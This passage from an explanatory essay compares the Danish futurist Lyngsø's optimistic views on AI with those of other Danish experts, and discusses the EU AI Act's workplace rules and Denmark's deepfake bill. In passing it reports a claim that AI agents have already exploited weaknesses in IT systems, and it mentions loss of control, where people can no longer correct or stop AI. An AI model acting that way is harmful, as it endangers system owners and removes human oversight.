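Her case for public discussion is more concrete because she proposes holding it in Denmark's evening schools, where adults take classes in their spare time. In the FORA Magazine article, she sees great potential in bringing more diverse groups together there. According to the company's summary, however, many of these schools struggle to attract younger people. It is also unclear how these discussions would change what banks or ministries do.

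Lyngsø's most political proposal is to democratise technology. By Delano's account, she used the term in Luxembourg to mean giving people a collective say. Margareta Mucibabici of the software company UiPath, her fellow speaker on the automation panel, used it to mean giving more people access to automation. These goals differ because every Dane could have a personal AI on their phone without having any say in what it records.

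She doesn't specify who would make these collective decisions, whether they would bind companies, or how Danes could enforce them against a firm in California. A vote wouldn't necessarily protect privacy either. A majority might well choose traceable money in the hope of less crime and more tax revenue, and people who wanted to keep their purchases private would then need rights that the majority couldn't vote away.

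Such rights usually come from legislation, but Lyngsø says very little about law in her known statements on AI. The closest source is a Future Navigator post, apparently from 2022, on the Law Society's Future Worlds 2050 project. Tara Chittenden wrote the project's report, and Lyngsø was one of the contributing experts. The post mentions the lack of a clear ethical framework for AI development and asks who will own, access and use personal data. It also warns that addictive algorithms could seriously harm individuals and the credibility of institutions. These concerns are sensible, but the post doesn't quote Lyngsø on them and proposes no rule.

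The 2022 interview, the accounts of her talks and her company's posts on AI contain no statement by Lyngsø on the AI Act (the EU's 2024 law on AI), human extinction, or loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. This doesn't mean that she is indifferent or opposed to regulation. Much of the material is older than the AI Act, most of it addresses business audiences, and she may have discussed all three subjects in Danish on Supertrends. She is also an adviser to the Lifeboat Foundation, which is concerned with threats to humanity, but someone can join such an organisation without thinking that AI is one of those threats.

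## Where does she stand in the Danish and European debate?

Lyngsø is more optimistic about AI than most of the Danish experts considered here, but not more optimistic than Lars Tvede, who co-hosts her podcast. Her former employer, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, is somewhere in the middle. No source shows her debating AI with any of the others, so this comparison is based on what each has published separately.

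### How large is the danger?

Christiane Vejlø, a technology expert and futures analyst, gives the gravest warning. In a June interview in Politiken, *Der er en ganske stor sandsynlighed for, at vi slet ikke eksisterer* (2026), she complained that the debate had mostly been about stolen jobs and cheating at school. She doesn't think the public has understood what it is already giving up. She thinks our humanity is at stake, and perhaps humankind too, with quite a high probability that we won't exist in 100 years.

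Losing our humanity (*menneskelighed*) and losing humankind (*menneskehed*) are very different dangers, though the Danish words are almost the same. If people let AI write their condolence letters and settle their quarrels, they may become less humane and still live long, comfortable lives. Humankind would die out only if something else happened, such as people losing the ability to stop AI systems that harm them. One can therefore accept Vejlø's warning about what people are giving up and still doubt the one about extinction, which is also vague, since "quite a high probability" could mean 10 per cent or 60.

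Gry Hasselbalch is worried for different reasons. She co-founded the think tank DataEthics.eu and sat on the EU's high-level expert group on AI, where she helped write the ethical requirements that later went into the AI Act. In *Inspiring women in AI*, an undated Taylor & Francis interview that is probably from 2025, she calls herself "more worried than excited". She is especially concerned about autonomous weapons, because people set ethical rules aside in a crisis. Her example is the pandemic, when there was no time to properly assess flawed AI systems, including some for deciding who would get a respirator. She has more faith in AI for health and sustainable development, which are also among Lyngsø's hopes, but expects the good projects to come from outside the global AI race.

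In *Seven Questions for Two Futurists*, an interview in the Copenhagen Institute's magazine FARSIGHT, Sofie Hvitved objects to treating AI as either a cure for everything or a threat to human existence. She thinks futurists should promote neither techno-optimism nor fear, though she admits to being anxious herself. Lyngsø's keynote advertisement warns that people can lose "everything", but Hvitved doubts that people who don't start using AI now will be left behind, because the tools will become more accessible. This is less reassuring for a graduate competing for a first job this year than for a pensioner who can wait.

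Tvede told the newspaper Jyllands-Posten in 2026 that AI will set people free and that the future will be fantastic. He is chief executive of Supertrends, a company with the same name as the podcast. Its software scans 5,000 publications a day for signs of new technology and, according to Columbus' *The AI that spots breakthroughs before we do*, now does work that used to take 160 experts. Columbus presents this as an achievement, but anyone who shares Lyngsø's hope that AI will free people for one another would want to know what those experts are doing now.

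Lyngsø is closest to Tvede in mood. The dangers she names, such as bias, scams and unprepared companies, are much smaller than human extinction, about which she has made no known statement.

### What causes it?

Lyngsø and her more worried compatriots agree that people are lazy. Lyngsø calls laziness "the way forward", while Hasselbalch, who calls humans "fundamentally lazy", concludes that they should decide in advance which tasks to keep doing themselves. Hasselbalch would let someone who is bad at maths use a chatbot to help with a budget, but thinks they should write an article without it, because people who stop writing lose the skill.

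*Du skal ikke bruge AI til at tænke for dig* (2026) makes a similar argument. Selina Juul, who founded the Danish movement against food waste, wrote it with the futurist Lene Rachel Andersen and the robotics expert Søren Peter Johansen. They want AI to make people think, not to think for them. They argue that getting a good answer from a chatbot requires a well-considered question, and that judging the answer requires a critical sense, which people lose if they stop using it. They mention pupils who hand in ChatGPT's work without reading it properly, but concede that these cases don't prove a general pattern in Danish schools.

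The disagreement about laziness is partly about which tasks people give up. Lyngsø was talking about payment cards and codes, and forgetting a PIN doesn't harm anyone's judgement. But if people let her digital twin or well-being account decide how they live, Juul, Andersen and Johansen's warning applies.

Vejlø's objection goes further, because she also values the effort itself. She thinks we endanger our humanity when we delegate responsibility, practical tasks and friction to AI. Her new book is called *Pinlige onkler*, or "Embarrassing uncles", and its subtitle refers to other things we will need in a future with AI. Someone who needs help moving a sofa might ask a neighbour, who would later ask him for a favour, but a personal AI can hire two movers in a minute. Lyngsø expects people to spend the time they save with one another, but people also get to know one another through some of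 these chores.

Yet Vejlø and Lyngsø want to protect much the same thing. In *Kunstig intelligens er ved at fravriste os alt det, der giver livet* (Momme, 2026), Vejlø warns that AI threatens human closeness, work and what gives life meaning. On the podcast The Only Constant, she has also discussed nine human traits that AI can't replicate, much as Lyngsø once listed empathy, ethics and laziness.

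Hasselbalch also blames the companies that build AI. She argues that a race for profit shapes the values in their models, and that the companies mainly support the most widely spoken languages because smaller ones are less profitable. In a video from the same interview, *AI's hidden costs*, she adds that the designers of the dominant systems have little confidence in people and want to replace "a very flawed human identity". This is a strong claim about their motives, and it is harder to check than the language example. That example, like the biased loan model, counts against Lyngsø's view that technology is neutral.

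Hvitved's colleague Bugge Holm Hansen calls it a myth that technology develops outside politics and culture, and says companies that benefit from the myth often spread it. He points out that a handful of private companies control much of AI's development, with little democratic oversight. Juul, Andersen and Johansen worry about Europe's dependence on the United States and China for advanced models, computing power and humanoid robots. Lyngsø hopes to make Denmark an AI hub, which would reduce that dependence if Danes built their own systems, but not if they only hosted servers for American ones.

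### Who should act?

Vejlø wants people to demand regulation. Juul, Andersen and Johansen want technical limits, human oversight and clear responsibility, partly because AI agents have already found and exploited weaknesses in IT systems. They are most specific about household robots, which they say should collect as little data as possible, show when they are recording and have private settings from the start. Lyngsø has proposed nothing this precise for the personal AI she expects everyone to have.

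Hvitved is wary of relying on regulation because she fears that people will wrongly believe heavy rules can stop AI, and then not bother to take part in building it. This is a good argument against expecting the law to stop AI, but a weak one against regulating how people use it, since such rules needn't stop anyone from building it.

Tvede's known statements on AI don't make clear who he thinks should act. He is planning an AI-powered media company in Denmark, which suggests confidence in entrepreneurs but doesn't show that he opposes regulation.

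Lyngsø asks individuals to be curious and society to decide together what it wants. Her position is closest to that of the Copenhagen Institute, where Holm Hansen also wants people to shape AI collectively. But he identifies who holds power now, which she rarely does.

### A personal AI that listens at work

Suppose a Danish insurance company gives its claims handlers a personal AI that listens to their calls and meetings and advises them. None of these people has commented on this exact case, so their reactions have to be inferred from their other statements.

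Lyngsø would probably welcome it, since it closely resembles the coach she wants everyone to have. It might detect that one handler does her best work on difficult claims before ten o'clock and recommend that she take routine calls in the afternoon, while giving a colleague different advice.

Hasselbalch would probably ask whether a new handler still learns to judge a claim herself. Juul, Andersen and Johansen would want to know who else is listening, how long the company keeps the recordings and whether the supplier may use them. Vejlø might ask whether the handler still turns to the colleague at the next desk, and Holm Hansen might ask who chose the system and for what purpose. Tvede would probably welcome the time the system saves.

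Under the AI Act, much depends on whether the system infers emotions from speech. *AI Act*, the European Commission's official overview, lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the practices prohibited since 2 February 2025. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice, and the ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons. So the company may not use software that detects irritation in a handler's tone, even if only to suggest a coffee break. The ban doesn't cover software that summarises what she said. Lyngsø once predicted "AI thought reading" that improves teamwork. If she meant software that guesses colleagues' moods from their voices, employers in the EU generally can't use it.

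The Act treats other AI tools for managing workers as high-risk, including those that monitor and evaluate employees or assign tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. High-risk tools are legal but come with extra duties. A coach whose advice only the handler sees may fall outside this category, but one that sends her manager a score almost certainly falls within it. Much of the management by data in Lyngsø's precision society probably does too. An employer will have to have competent people oversee such a system and inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

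These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review explains. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists unfinished technical standards as one reason for the delay. Until December 2027, the insurance company can score its handlers without following the high-risk rules, although the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already limits what it may record and keep.

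According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), organisations that use AI must already take measures to support the AI literacy of the people who work with it. This is close to Lyngsø's advice to train one's "curiosity muscle", except that the law puts the duty on the employer.

### Denmark's bill on deepfakes

Denmark is also preparing a law against one of the harms that Lyngsø warned about in 2022. On 8 October 2026 the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill to ban sharing lifelike digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without their consent. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that a central aim is to make social media companies remove such imitations quickly. Stampe hoped the law would take effect at New Year, but by early December there were no reports that parliament had passed it. The bill is already late,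 because an earlier draft, described in IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), was due to take effect on 1 July.

The bill has an exception for satire, parody and political or social criticism. According to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), the exception doesn't cover misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. Stampe admits that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. Somebody once turned a selfie of hers into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she found this deeply intrusive even if the video carried a satire label.

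The law would help more against fake news than against scams. Platforms can take down a fake video of a politician on social media, and Stampe mentions hundreds of false posts about Greenland that misused the politician Karsten Hønge. But when a scammer phones a grandmother in her grandson's voice, there is no post to remove. The bill probably wouldn't add much in that case, since fraud is already a crime.

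The bill would also apply only in Denmark. The culture ministry (Kulturministeriet) notes in its text of the 2025 political agreement behind the bill that content removed in Denmark may still be visible from other countries. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) therefore suggests that the EU may need a common category of illegal content. The EU has already gone further on sexual deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, such as "nudification" apps.

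### Can curiosity correct power?

The best argument against Lyngsø's approach is that an individual's curiosity can't counter the power of companies and states. A claims handler may learn exactly how her AI coach works and still be unable to switch it off, because her employer bought it and the supplier decided what it records. Holm Hansen similarly argues that the real challenge is whether people collectively make AI serve human needs, not whether individuals get left behind.

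Lyngsø's best reply comes from her call for people to decide together what they want from technology. On this reading, they should be curious partly so that they can take part in those decisions. Claims handlers who have all tried the coach and looked at its settings would know to ask their union to demand that the company delete recordings after a day and send no scores to managers.

Regulation also depends on curious people, because the ban on emotion recognition won't help the handler much if nobody in the office notices that the software is analysing her voice for emotion.

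But her reply works only if the group has some power. A union can threaten to strike and a regulator can impose fines, but an evening-school class can do neither. For example, the ethical requirements from the EU expert group Hasselbalch worked on became binding on companies only after lawmakers put them into the AI Act.
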